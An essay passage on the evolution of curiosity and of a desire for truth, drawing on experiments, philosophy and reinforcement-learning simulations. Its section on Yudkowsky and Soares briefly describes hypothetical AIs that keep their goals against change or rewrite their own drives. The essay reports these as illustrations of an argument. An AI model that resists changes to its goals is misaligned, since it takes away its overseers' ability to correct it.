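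This explains why learners are attracted to things that are neither too easy nor too hard. Infants look longest at moderately complex sequences of events, and Oudeyer cites an experiment in which 17-month-olds paid more attention to artificial language patterns they could learn than to ones they couldn't. But these results also fit the surprise account, because a child has to be somewhat familiar with a pattern before anything in it can be surprising. Progress is also hard to measure. A creature that compared its errors now with its errors a minute ago would seem to make great progress by looking away from a leaf in the wind and staring at a white wall. To avoid this, it has to compare its errors on similar activities, and it is not clear how animals would do so.

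Dubey and Griffiths argue that curiosity tracks expected future usefulness. Their model implies that people should be most curious about things they half know when familiar things are likely to come up again, and about things they know least when anything might come up. To test this, they showed 40 trivia questions to 298 people recruited online. People were generally most curious about the questions on which they had medium confidence. They could then see any of the answers before a quiz on ten of the questions, but had to wait ten seconds for each one. Participants who were told that the quiz would favour questions they felt confident about mostly looked up answers on which they had medium confidence. Those who were told that every question was equally likely to come up mostly looked up the answers they knew least.

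This is what the model predicts. But each correct answer in the quiz earned 8 cents, so participants had a reason besides curiosity to look up the answers most likely to help them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people prepare sensibly for a quiz than that they are more curious about useful information.

A later pair of experiments avoids this problem, because the participants could not earn anything by learning more. In *If it's important, then I am curious*, Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo had 240 people read one article about fruit flies and one about rats. One article explained how research on the animal could help medicine, and the other questioned whether it could. On a scale from 1 to 7, curiosity about the animal rose by 1.04 points after the favourable article and by 0.44 after the sceptical one. Participants then had to pick five facts to read from a list with four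 about each animal. On average they picked three about the animal that seemed useful and two about the other.

The favourable articles also made people feel that they understood the animal better, which might explain their curiosity. In a second experiment, with 203 people, Dubey and colleagues compared three articles about fruit flies that improved people's sense of understanding by similar amounts. Curiosity rose most, by 1.15 points, after an article about the flies' importance to medicine. It rose less after one about their importance to the environment, and the rise after one with interesting facts about how they reproduce could have been chance. People who came to see the flies as more useful became more curious about them, even after the researchers allowed for changes in understanding and for how surprising the article was.

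So curiosity depends partly on how useful a subject seems. But as Dubey and colleagues point out, the favourable articles made the importance of the research so plain that participants may have rated it as useful without believing that it was. Usefulness also cannot explain all curiosity, since people click pens that may give them a shock without expecting the result to be useful.

The three accounts may be compatible, because usefulness could explain why curiosity evolved while surprise or progress is what curious creatures respond to. An animal cannot calculate how useful an unfamiliar fact will be. But if surprising or learnable facts were useful more often than others, an animal that responded to surprise or progress would have got much of the benefit without calculating usefulness.

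### A broad interest in a small share of truths

All three accounts explain why almost nobody counts blades of grass. Someone counting them has no definite expectation that the number could contradict, doesn't get better at predicting anything, and can't foresee a use for the result. If any of these accounts is right, curiosity is selective, because it responds to signs, such as surprise, that most truths lack.

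People can become curious about any subject, including pens, fruit flies and the death of the dinosaurs, even when it has nothing to do with their needs. If one patch of a lawn turned blue overnight, the lawn's owner would want to know why. This rules out the narrowest version of the rival view, that evolution made people interested only in matters such as predators, food and mates. Curiosity seems to extend to any subject but to be selective about which truths within it.

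An animal that gives up some of its reward for useless information does not necessarily want truth regardless of its use. Outside the laboratory, information about food is rarely useless. A monkey that finds out what was in the tree it didn't choose can go there next time. The experimenters made the information useless but kept the usual signs that it is useful, such as uncertainty and the size of the prize. A creature that was curious only about useful things would still respond to these signs, and the monkeys' greater curiosity about larger prizes fits this explanation. Bennett and colleagues suggest something similar about people. In natural settings it may be impossible to calculate what a piece of information is worth, so a general bias towards gathering it could be beneficial, at least where exploring means giving up little and there is much uncertainty.

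In the model of the two dispositions, useless curiosity of this sort is a false alarm, which does little harm if the fact takes little effort to learn. A cue that produces many false alarms may also miss few useful facts. Surprise also takes hardly any effort to detect. An animal has to predict what will happen in order to act, so it notices when a prediction fails without further checking.

None of this excludes Papineau's weaker claim, that people have a slight preference for truth on every subject in addition to their stronger interests. Testing it would mean offering people truths that are unsurprising, teach them nothing further, have no apparent use and take almost no effort to learn, and seeing whether they accept them. Only parts of the existing experiments come close to this. Curiosity rose a little even after the sceptical articles about rats and fruit flies, but those articles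 may have been interesting in other ways. People's choice of facts isn't evidence for the claim either, because they had to read five facts and only four were available about each animal, so they had to read at least one about the animal that seemed useless.

Outside the laboratory, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, studied 15 Reddit communities devoted to subjects such as football, films and personal finance. They used a language model to collect claims about causes and effects from three years of posts, and compared these with the "why" questions people asked the following year. On average, 91.7% of the nouns in a community's questions had already appeared in its claims about causes. They conclude that people are mostly curious about things that already have a place in their beliefs. This fits the finding that curiosity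 needs some familiarity with a subject, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because three years of posts probably contain most of the nouns a community ever uses, and people go to these communities to ask about the subjects they cover.

### Truths that people would rather not know

Dubey and colleagues, citing a 2010 review by Sweeny and three co-authors, note that people sometimes avoid information even when it could be useful to them. For example, a man who fears that he is seriously ill may put off a test, although an early diagnosis would give him a better chance of treatment. The Reddit questions show a milder pattern that may be related. Shi and colleagues found that nouns with pleasant associations were more likely to appear in "why" questions than nouns with unpleasant ones. In a community about dating, more than 18% of the pleasant nouns appeared in such questions, compared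 with 10% of the unpleasant ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that people want to understand successes in order to repeat them, and that some people avoid bad subjects because the subjects make them uncomfortable. But what people ask in public may differ from what they wonder about in private.

People don't always avoid bad news. Bennett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people facing an unavoidable electric shock preferred to learn about it early. Avoiding bad news is therefore compatible with a general desire for truth, if that desire is one preference among many. The man who puts off his test may want to know the result but be even more afraid of hearing it. Good's theorem doesn't settle what he should do, because it assumes that learning does no harm in itself, and bad news can make a person miserable long before it helps him.

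People's avoidance of useful truths is a greater problem for the idea that curiosity closely follows usefulness. Some people avoid learning a medical diagnosis, though it may be among the most useful truths they could learn. A creature that wanted truths in proportion to their usefulness would be eager to know it. Selection may have favoured some reluctance to learn unpleasant facts about oneself, perhaps because positive illusions are beneficial. Or fear may interfere with curiosity without any benefit.

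### Whether curiosity aims at truth, knowledge or novelty

Every picture on a screen of random noise is new to the viewer, yet the viewer gets bored. This counts against the idea that curious creatures want only novelty. It is less clear whether they want knowledge, true belief or simply an answer.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that most animals can't want knowledge as such, because they have no concept of knowledge. In his view, a lost bee flies in loops because of something like the question of where the hive is, and stops when the question is answered. It isn't trying to change its own state of mind. Carruthers says in some passages that only knowledge properly satisfies curiosity, and in others that any belief that answers the question will do. Nagel objects to the second version because a false belief answers a question just as well as a true one, and if curiosity only made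 hesitant animals confident, it might do them more harm than good.

She compares curiosity to thirst. Brain cells respond to the concentration of ions in the blood, but the function of thirst is to keep the right amount of fluid in the whole body. Similarly, the brain detects surprise, but the function of curiosity is to gain knowledge. An animal can be surprised without gaining knowledge, as when an illusion leaves it with a false belief.

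The comparison explains how a rat or an octopus can be curious without thinking about knowledge, but it weakens the claim that such animals want knowledge. If they find surprise rewarding, then surprise is their proximate goal, and they evolved to pursue it because it led to knowledge. The evidence from animals would then support a tendency that usually leads to true beliefs, rather than a desire for truth itself.

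Human curiosity seems to involve more than an appetite for surprise. After watching a magic trick, some people will risk an electric shock to learn how it worked, although they could get another surprise by asking to see a different trick. Nagel could reply that the explanation may be surprising too. The lottery experiment suggests that people may instead simply dislike uncertainty. A model in which uncertainty was unpleasant explained the choices of 37 of the 40 participants better than one in which they cared only about money. But Bennett and colleagues point out that a model in which people enjoy gaining information would make the same predictions, so the choices alone can't show which is right.

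Wanting to end uncertainty differs from wanting the truth, because a false answer can end uncertainty as completely as a true one. The informative cards in the lottery were always right, so the participants never had to choose between feeling certain and being right. An experimenter could separate the two desires by asking a question of no practical importance and letting people choose between a quick answer that is often wrong and a slow one that is nearly always right. People who only wanted to stop wondering would have little reason to wait if they could believe the quick answer.

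## Whether the evolved desire is for truth itself or for what truth brings

Suppose that people do want the truth, and not merely an end to wondering. They might still want it only for what it brings. Imagine four women who live beside a river. Every morning each of them walks a few steps out of her way to see how high the water has risen against a certain rock, which shows whether it is safe to cross. Tomorrow everyone will leave the valley for good, by a road that doesn't cross the river, so on this last morning the level is certain to be useless. What each woman does depends on what her concern for truth consists of:

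- An inborn final desire: natural selection built the desire, and she wants to know the level for its own sake. She looks as usual, unless she is in a hurry.
- A final desire acquired in life: she came to want truths for their own sake because true beliefs kept bringing her other things she wanted. She looks too, though her interest might fade if truth stopped bringing rewards.
- An instrumental policy: she seeks truths because any of them might pay. She knows that this one won't, so she doesn't look.
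- A habit with no goal behind it: the sight of the path sets her walking towards the rock, whether or not she wants to know anything. She looks as usual.

Being certain that a truth is useless therefore stops only the woman with the policy from seeking it. If fog hid the rock, the woman with the habit would still walk to it, while the women with final desires would stay on the path because they would learn nothing by walking there. Nobody could tell the inborn desire from the acquired one by watching the women that morning, because the difference lies in their pasts.

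### Evolutionary function and personal motives

All four concerns could have evolved because true beliefs helped people reproduce. Selection could also have produced the instrumental policy, by making people ready to believe that any truth might prove useful. But a desire for truth, like the desire for sex, isn't instrumental just because it evolved by helping people reproduce. A woman may want to know the level because that kind of curiosity helped her ancestors reproduce, but that isn't her reason for looking.

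Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, explains in the essay *Thou Art Godshatter* why evolved creatures want many things instead of wanting only to reproduce. Before the twentieth century, nobody had an explicit idea of inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an individual's success in passing on genes, including through relatives. In principle, a creature could want nothing else. Yudkowsky argues that it would not need a separate drive to eat, because it would eat as long as it knew that it would otherwise die without reproducing. It would also give up sweets if they began to reduce its number of descendants.

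For millions of years, natural selection worked on brains that could not reason far ahead, so it didn't produce a creature whose only motive was to pass on its genes. An animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. It doesn't have to foresee any of this if the fruit tastes good. By the time human ancestors could reason about distant consequences, their brains already rewarded them for eating, building nests, helping siblings and, on Yudkowsky's list, "discovering important truths". They used their new ability to work out how to get more of these rewards, which was a far smaller change than replacing all their motives with one.

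On Yudkowsky's account, the desire to find things out is final, like hunger. It is also older than human reasoning, whereas Papineau thinks the desire for truth arose in creatures that could already reason about means and ends and think about beliefs. A reward that evolved before any animal had the concept of truth must have been for something simpler, such as surprise. People may later have turned it into a desire for truth itself, but Yudkowsky doesn't show that they did. He also calls human curiosity "not undiscriminating", because it responds to particular features of problems. His account therefore supports a final desire, but a more selective one than Papineau's.

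### How people could come to value truth for its own sake

People might also come to desire truth for its own sake during their lives. The best-known account of how this could happen comes from a debate about why knowledge should be better than a true belief reached by an unreliable method. Linda Zagzebski's analogy is that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that people value kinds of things as well as particular instances. If things of one kind regularly lead to something people value, people come to value that kind and every instance of it, even one that leads to nothing they value. For example, they value having money, although some of it will never buy them any pleasure.

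People can value something for what it brings without valuing it for its own sake. Aspirin regularly relieves headaches, but relief that comes from aspirin is no better than relief that comes by itself. By contrast, people probably first value good motives because they lead to good actions, but come to think that a good action done from a good motive is better than the same action done from a bad one. They may even value a good motive that leads to no action. Goldman and Olsson call this change value autonomization. They intend it as a claim about how people assign value, and acknowledge that it does not yet have rigorous empirical support.

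Goldman and Olsson apply the idea to reliable ways of forming beliefs, which people value at first because they lead to truth and later value for their own sake. Wrenn applies it to truth itself. Acting on true beliefs usually gets people what they want, so they may come to value true beliefs even when those beliefs are of no use. He compares this to some bureaucrats coming to see filing reports on time as an end in itself.

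Wrenn also suggests a mechanism, evaluative conditioning. When people repeatedly encounter something neutral alongside something they like, they often come to like the neutral thing too, even when it appears alone. Advertisers rely on this when they show a product beside a pleasant picture. To come to like truth this way, people have to notice their true beliefs when things go well. Wrenn thinks they do, because people tend to credit their successes to their own skill and knowledge and blame their failures on circumstances. A man who finds mushrooms where he expected them credits his knowledge of the wood, but if he finds none he blames the weather. So he connects true belief with success and seldom with failure. Wrenn calls this account plausible but conjectural.

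The same bias could also weaken the desire for truth. Failure often reveals a false belief, but a man who always blames the weather won't learn to dislike being wrong. He may come to like the feeling of being right, which he can have without checking anything. Conditioning might therefore produce a taste for confidence as easily as a taste for truth. It is also unclear why people would come to value truth for its own sake, as they do good motives, rather than only for its effects, as they do aspirin. Goldman and Olsson offer no rule for predicting which means people will come to value for their own sakes.

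If Wrenn is right, selection need not have favoured a desire for truth. It could have favoured a general ability to acquire likings from experience, which helps people deal with food, places and other people, and the desire for truth would be a by-product. But conditioning and selection could also have worked together. Papineau thinks it plausible that adults' preferences depend partly on what rewarded them as they grew up, and that selection may have made a preference for truth easier to acquire in this way.

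### Evidence that the desire is inborn or acquired

The age at which a motive appears is one way to tell whether it is inborn. Berlyne observed that young animals play and explore too early to have learned that this leads to food. Nagel cites an 1899 study of white rats in which Willard Small wrote that their curiosity at three weeks "is inordinate and overbalances fear". Rats that young have had little time to learn that finding things out brings rewards, so conditioning is unlikely to have created their curiosity.

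This evidence doesn't settle whether people are born with a desire for truth. Children begin to understand that beliefs can be false between the ages of three and four. Before that, they presumably can't want their beliefs to be true rather than false. By that age, they have already spent years getting food, toys and attention by acting on true beliefs. Conditioning could therefore explain a desire for truth as such, though it comes too late to explain curiosity. Perhaps inborn curiosity leads children to many true beliefs, and their success with these beliefs then teaches them to care about being right.

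The two explanations also make different predictions about upbringing. If the desire comes mainly from conditioning, people should care most about truth on subjects where true beliefs have often helped them. The children of mushroom gatherers, for example, should care more about being right about mushrooms than about stars. Researchers can't raise children in homes where true beliefs never help them, but they could raise some young rats in enclosures where exploring often leads to food and others in enclosures where it never does, then put them all in an unfamiliar place without food. If both groups explored it equally, this would favour an inborn motive. If the rats that had found food explored more, conditioning would at least have strengthened their curiosity, though they might also be looking for food.

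### Whether a final desire is more stable

Selection may have favoured a final desire for truth over an instrumental one because a final desire is more stable. Someone who wants truth only as a means loses interest whenever a truth looks useless, and so misses the truths that unexpectedly turn out to be useful, which a person who wants truth for its own sake would keep looking for.

In the earlier model, when the usefulness cue picked out only half of the useful facts, a person with a strong enough final desire for truth would get a net gain of 1,604 units that someone who ignored every useless-looking fact would miss.

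But someone who wants truth only as a means could get this gain too, if she knew that such facts are worth learning on average. People insure their houses every year without wanting insurance for its own sake, although in most years it brings them nothing. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a creature that acted only for the sake of consequences would investigate without a specific reason if it knew that it would otherwise miss a lot of important knowledge. He is responding to the worry that such a creature would be curious only when it saw a specific reason to be.

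A person with such a policy would still give up on a truth she was certain was useless. If she was right, she would lose nothing, whereas a final desire for truth would have led her to waste effort pursuing it. So a final desire does better only among people who can't be relied on to follow the policy well.

Early humans may have been such people, since Papineau supposes they had not noticed how useful truth is in general. Their experience might not have taught them this either, because someone who learned facts that look useless could easily go a long time without finding a use for any of them.

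Even people who accept the policy can misjudge particular cases. With the model's numbers, a fact is worth learning if it has a better than one in 500 chance of being useful. Someone who put the chance for an unmarked fact at one in 600, when it was really five in 896 (about one in 179), would ignore the fact. She could repeat this mistake with one fact after another while still agreeing that knowledge is generally worth having.

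Others might judge every case correctly and still not learn, because learning takes effort now and any benefit may be years away. A person loses only about 1.8 units on average by skipping one of these facts, so it is easy to skip them all, one at a time. A final desire for truth helps because it makes finding out rewarding straight away, just as a pleasant taste rewards an animal for eating long before the food helps it through the winter.

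Early humans plausibly had all these weaknesses, so the stability argument gives us good reason to think selection favoured something more than an instrumental policy. But a habit would be stable too, since it doesn't depend on judgements about usefulness. To show that selection favoured a desire over a habit, we have to appeal to flexibility. If a fallen tree blocked the path to the rock, a woman who wanted to know the river's level would look for another place to see it or ask somebody, while a woman with only a habit might stop at the tree.

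### Bernard Williams on sharing information

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different argument that people need to value truth for its own sake. *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz, 2018) explains that he imagined a small society with a common language but no writing. Its members are in different places at different times, so they can learn far more by sharing what they find out than alone. This works only if they take care to get things right, which Williams called accuracy, and tell others what they really believe, which he called sincerity. But most of the benefit of one person's accuracy and sincerity goes to other people.

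Suppose 20 people each have something different to check. Checking takes 1 unit of effort, and the result is worth 0.2 units to every member of the group, including the person who checked. If everyone checks, each person gains 4 units for 1 unit of effort, a net gain of 3. But anyone who leaves the checking to the other 19 gains 3.8. If everyone reasons like this, nobody checks and nobody gains. Williams concluded that the members must regard accuracy and sincerity as worth having for their own sake, or free riders will ruin the arrangement. Queloz calls this "self-effacing functionality", meaning that a practice is useful only because people don't engage in it for its usefulness.

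Unlike the stability argument, Williams's argument doesn't depend on surprises. Even if the 20 people knew exactly what each fact was worth, those who valued truth only for what it brought them personally would still check too little.

Williams's argument gives less support to the view that natural selection produced the desire. In the example, someone with a gene that made her check would lose 0.8 units overall, while the other members gained. Selection among individuals would work against the gene, unless the people she helped were close relatives or the group rewarded careful informants. But Williams was not making a claim about human evolution. He said that his imaginary society was not the Pleistocene, the period in which much of human evolution took place. His argument shows why a community would want to teach its children to value truth for its own sake.

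Williams also thought that people can't come to value something for its own sake merely by seeing that this would be useful. They have to be able to connect it with their emotions and with other things they value. The ancient Greeks connected truthfulness with honour and shame, while people in other periods have connected it with freedom and self-respect. If he is right, someone convinced by the stability argument could not simply decide to have a final desire for truth. She would have to get it from her genes, experience or upbringing.

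Such a desire could survive its owner's finding out why she has it. Queloz argues on Williams's behalf that a person can think truthfulness useful without thinking that it is *only* useful. Similarly, people who learn why sugar tastes good usually go on liking it.

### Experiments that make a reward worthless

Psychologists have a standard way to find out why an animal works for a reward. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. Then they test whether it still presses the lever, usually without giving it any food, so that it can't learn from the results. If it presses less, it was pressing because it wanted the food, but if it presses as much as before, it was probably acting from habit.

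Papineau describes a variation by Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues, who taught hungry rats that pressing a bar produced dry food pellets and that pressing a lever produced sugar water, which also satisfies hunger. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats chose the lever only if they had previously learned that sugar water was better for thirst than pellets. Pressing the lever had never relieved their thirst before.

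The rats may have worked out that the lever produced sugar water and that sugar water would relieve their thirst. Papineau suggests instead that drinking sugar water when thirsty had made them want it for itself. Other experiments by Dickinson support this, suggesting that the rats would go on wanting it even if they later found that it didn't relieve thirst. If so, they had acquired a final desire from a reward, much as Wrenn thinks people may do with truth.

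Researchers could adapt the method to information. Suppose that people play a game in which a prize lies behind one of two doors, and they can press a key and wait a few seconds to see which. After many rounds, the experimenters start paying the same amount whichever door a player opens. Dickinson's rats chose the lever only after they had tried sugar water when thirsty, so the players should first play some rounds without the key and see for themselves that the prize's location no longer matters. Then they get the key back. In a last stage, the key does nothing. A second group plays the same game, except that the prize's location never affects their pay. The four kinds of concern for truth predict different results:

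| Kind of concern | Key shows the useless location | Key shows nothing | Effect of earlier rounds in which the location mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn final desire | Keep pressing | Stop | Little or none |
| Acquired final desire | Keep pressing | Stop | More pressing while the key works |
| Instrumental policy | Stop | Stop | None, once players are sure the location is useless |
| Habit | Keep pressing | Keep pressing at first | More pressing at both stages |

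In the lottery experiment with the five cards, some participants paid to see a result they couldn't change instead of watching meaningless cards for free. Neither an instrumental policy nor a habit of watching cards easily explains this. But information had often been useful to the participants throughout their lives, so the result can't show whether their desire to know was inborn. The game with the doors could show that a few dozen rewarding rounds make people care more about useless facts. This would establish that people can acquire a final desire for information, but not how much of their ordinary curiosity they acquired this way.

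## Whether a good enough planner would need the desire at all

A desire for truth for its own sake helps people who misjudge which inquiries are worth making. Someone who judged this as well as her evidence allowed still couldn't foresee which odd-looking facts would prove useful, but she could look into them as a means to other things she wants, so the desire would not make her more successful.

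Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another writer on artificial intelligence, take this position in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an essay that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to share human feelings such as curiosity.

### Learning from past surprises

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge is sometimes valuable in ways nobody can foresee. But they hold that a mind could investigate things without delighting in discovery.

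Yudkowsky and Soares consider a person who digs up an odd-looking patch of dirt out of curiosity, with no reason to think it important, and finds buried treasure. They answer the objection that no calculation could have told a machine to dig there by arguing that human curiosity already depends on a rough sense of what is worth investigating. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about finding their hands still attached to their wrists in the morning. Another kind of mind could look back at cases in which curiosity proved useful and form the general idea of information that turns out to be valuable for non-obvious reasons. It could then seek such information without any feeling about it. It might investigate every mysterious squawk, dig up discoloured patches only when digging was easy,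 and adjust this policy as it saw what worked.

Suppose, for example, that the mind has records of 1,000 discoloured patches, and that 4 of them hid something worth 50 hours of work on average. Digging up a patch is then worth an average of 12 minutes of work, so the mind should dig if it takes less time than that. If 3 of the 4 finds were among the 100 patches near old ruins, a patch near ruins is worth an hour and a half of digging and a patch elsewhere is worth about three minutes. The mind doesn't need any idea of what a particular patch might hide. Textbooks usually calculate the value of information by adding up what each possible answer would be worth, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a mind can also estimate how often information of a certain kind proves useful later.

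This is a good answer to the claim that only curiosity could lead anyone to the treasure. But the policy depends on having enough records. A mind that had seen only 100 patches dug up would have about a two-in-three chance of having seen no treasure, and might conclude that digging is never worthwhile. A good planner would realise that 100 cases prove little, and might dig up more patches to learn whether digging is worthwhile. That takes time too, and a short-lived creature may not live long enough to make up for it.

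### Three things that people call curiosity

In an earlier essay, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people often conflate: curiosity as something people enjoy and value for its own sake, the evolved drive that pushes humans to investigate, and the work that this drive does, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until one can explain it. Soares thinks that a capable AI would have to do this work but wouldn't necessarily value curiosity as people do. Similarly, an AI that had to fetch coffee would keep out of the way of trucks even if it didn't fear death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee after a truck had hit it.

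People, too, can have one of these without the others. A man may feel a strong urge to read about a film star's divorce and still think it a waste of time. A historian may care about medieval taxes even when she is too tired to feel curious about them. And someone who needs to pass an exam may read a dull book to the end while feeling more curious about almost anything else.

The argument from unpredictable benefits supports widespread inquiry on its own. To explain why anyone should want truth in itself, it also needs the premise that early humans would not have inquired enough without that desire. Papineau includes this premise.

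Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation of what information is worth. Whatever else the AI wanted, its resources would be limited, and the drive would waste some of them on things like useless puzzle games. Human curiosity is also badly tuned to modern life, because it is far older than science. People long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while the much more useful mathematical explanation often bores students.

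This makes sense for a mind that regards its curiosity as a tool, but the same essay gives a reason to think a mind that valued truth for its own sake would refuse the exchange. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to make as many titanium cubes as possible. It could foresee that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back, but it would still refuse because there would be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a mind that valued truth for its own sake would foresee that the calculation would lead it to ignore useless truths. It wants those truths now, so it has a reason to keep the desire, unless other things it wants outweigh them. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for this, because they treat the drive as separate from whatever makes a mind approve of it, and they expect the exchange only where a mind doesn't already prefer to investigate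 in an emotional way.

They think a superintelligence would most likely just calculate what information is worth, but they don't claim that every AI will. An AI whose makers rewarded it for exploring might develop likings of its own, though these probably wouldn't resemble human curiosity.

### Building in a desire instead of knowledge

Early humans were not superintelligent, so selection may have had to work with minds that judged the worth of information poorly. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show when it is best for such a mind to desire things other than reproductive success. Their paper is about desires in general, such as those for food and sex, but it also applies to a desire to find things out.

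In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, and each choice gives it some probability of success, which might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference that accepting makes to the probability of success, and $\delta$ the agent's estimate of this difference. Selection can also give the agent a liking of strength $y$ for the option itself, where success has a value of 1. The agent should accept whenever $\Delta > 0$, but it actually accepts whenever

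$$y + \delta > 0$$

If the agent handles its information flawlessly, the best value of $y$ is zero, because a liking for the option could only lead it to accept when it should refuse. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that, apart from special cases, only such an agent does best by wanting nothing but success.

Suppose an agent can look into something odd, but always underestimates the benefit of looking by 0.02. If looking would raise its chance of success by 0.01, it thinks looking would lower the chance by 0.01, and doesn't look. A liking of 0.02 corrects this mistake exactly. It also does no harm when looking really would lower the chance by 0.01, because the agent's estimate is then −0.03 and it still doesn't look. But if an agent sometimes underestimates the benefit by 0.04 and is otherwise right, no single liking can correct its mistakes. With a liking of 0.02, it would still miss some useful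 truths and would sometimes look when it shouldn't.

An inborn liking has to make up only for what the agent fails to understand. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need an inborn liking for courtship. If selection shaped curiosity this way, the inborn desire to know should be strongest where the usefulness of knowledge is hardest to see. The experiments with articles about fruit flies don't fit this very well, since readers became more curious about the flies when the flies seemed more useful. Perhaps the readers' ratings combined curiosity with an ordinary wish for useful information.

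Evolution could in principle have improved the agent's estimates instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this would have been much harder. Mutations can easily make sexual urges stronger or weaker, but they could hardly produce a person born knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth, and how this varies with age and health. A summary of what people now know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and would probably still be a worse guide than our tastes. A slight pleasure in looking at unfamiliar things may likewise have been much easier to evolve than inborn knowledge of how often each kind of unfamiliar thing is useful.

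*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes a division of labour between evolution and the individual. Evolution has established that food is good for us, but only the individual knows where the food is. If people are born wanting food and use what they know to get it, they can make the best choice. By the same reasoning, a desire to investigate odd things could reflect the results of many thousands of earlier lives. An early human could not have collected these results herself, because she had only her own memory and what others told her. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine could consult all of recorded history.

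### Searching for the best reward

In 2009 and 2010, a group of computer scientists and psychologists used simulations to study which desires make a limited learner most successful. Their agents were programs that learn by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. The researchers measured an agent's fitness separately, by counting its meals. They searched through many rules for giving reward and picked the one that produced the highest average fitness. The search represented natural selection, and the reward represented a creature's likes and dislikes.

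Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but it couldn't eat when it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward rules. Every rule that beat the best rule based on food alone also made thirst unpleasant. But too strong a dislike of thirst was harmful, because the agent kept itself from being thirsty and didn't eat often enough.

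A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to curiosity. The grid contained two boxes, and food escaped from an opened box unless the agent ate it immediately. In one version, there was no food in the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did then could increase its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward rules nevertheless made it less unpleasant to be hungry while a box was opening, so the agent kept opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps. When food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and it began eating at once. An agent rewarded only for eating had to learn all this after the food arrived.

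The best reward therefore favours acts that have no immediate fitness value. But the result was a liking for opening boxes, which is much narrower than a desire for truth on every subject. The search could not have found anything more general, because the rules could refer only to the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. The boxes also came to hold food in every simulated life. In the terms of the earlier model, the liking is a selective disposition with boxes as the usefulness cue.

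Planning ability alone would not have given the agent the same advantage. Even a brilliant planner with no inherited knowledge would have had no particular reason to expect food in the boxes. It might have practised opening them in case they became useful, but it would have been guessing, whereas the best reward rule reflected what had happened in many other simulated lives.

A broader motive emerged when Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird couldn't see it without going there. Besides rewarding the bird for eating, the rules could give it a bonus for doing things that it hadn't recently done in the same place. The best rule gave the bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating. In a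 life of 10,000 steps, the results were:

| What the bird was rewarded for | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, with a large bonus for doing what it hadn't done lately | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating kept expecting worms where it had found them before, so it did worse than one that moved at random. The bonus made it search all the corridors repeatedly. This is closer to a taste for variety than to a desire for truth, since the bird could not remember which corridors it had just found empty. Still, it shows that a broad motive with no direct connection to food can be worth having.

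### What better planning does to the advantage

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used the same corridors to test whether better planners need the bonus less. This time the bird could see the worm from anywhere. They varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, from none to nine, and searched for the best reward for each depth.

With no planning at all, the bird moved at random and the bonus made no difference. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could always find a route to the worm, and no bonus could improve on rewarding only eating. Between these extremes the bonus helped a great deal, and in some cases a bird with it did at least as well as a bird without it that could plan two steps further ahead. So the advantage disappears when planning is good enough, but Papineau's early humans would have been roughly middling planners,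 the kind the bonus helps most.

The comparison with curiosity is loose, because this bird could see where the food was. It needed to get close enough to plan a route, and the bonus helped by keeping it moving. The version with hidden worms is a better test of whether a planner needs a motive to explore. There, the bird ate almost nothing without the bonus, however far ahead it planned, because it couldn't keep track of where it had looked. Sorg and colleagues compared it with a more capable agent that remembered which corridors it had checked and planned accordingly. The bird with the bonus ate about 65% as much as this agent.

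Looking further ahead is therefore not enough to make a desire to explore unnecessary. The planner also has to represent what it doesn't know and how exploring would change that. An agent with both abilities searches the corridors as a means of finding worms, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and in this case it does better than the agent with the drive.

In another of their experiments, the best motive for a limited mind included a strong reluctance to explore. The agent had to get past a dark room where it couldn't tell its position, and it never learned to cross the room properly. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept going in and coming out on the same side. The best reward gave it a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried and a large penalty for being where its predictions kept failing. It then took the long way round and ate 99% as much as the best agent that avoided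 the room. In a different world, where a giant fan blew the agent off course, the same reward did about 97% as well as the one the researchers had found for that world. So a fairly crude set of likes and dislikes can be useful in more than one environment.

These simulations are old and very simple models of selection. The researchers decided in advance what the rewards could depend on, and they chose the best rule by trying thousands of them, not by letting a population compete and reproduce. More importantly, agents could plan further ahead or remember more without giving anything up. Real brains use a lot of energy, and selection would have favoured better planning only if it was worth that energy. So although the simulations can show that a good planner needs no bonus, they can't show whether evolution was more likely to produce a good planner or a mediocre one that likes exploring.

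### How well usefulness can be predicted, and at what price

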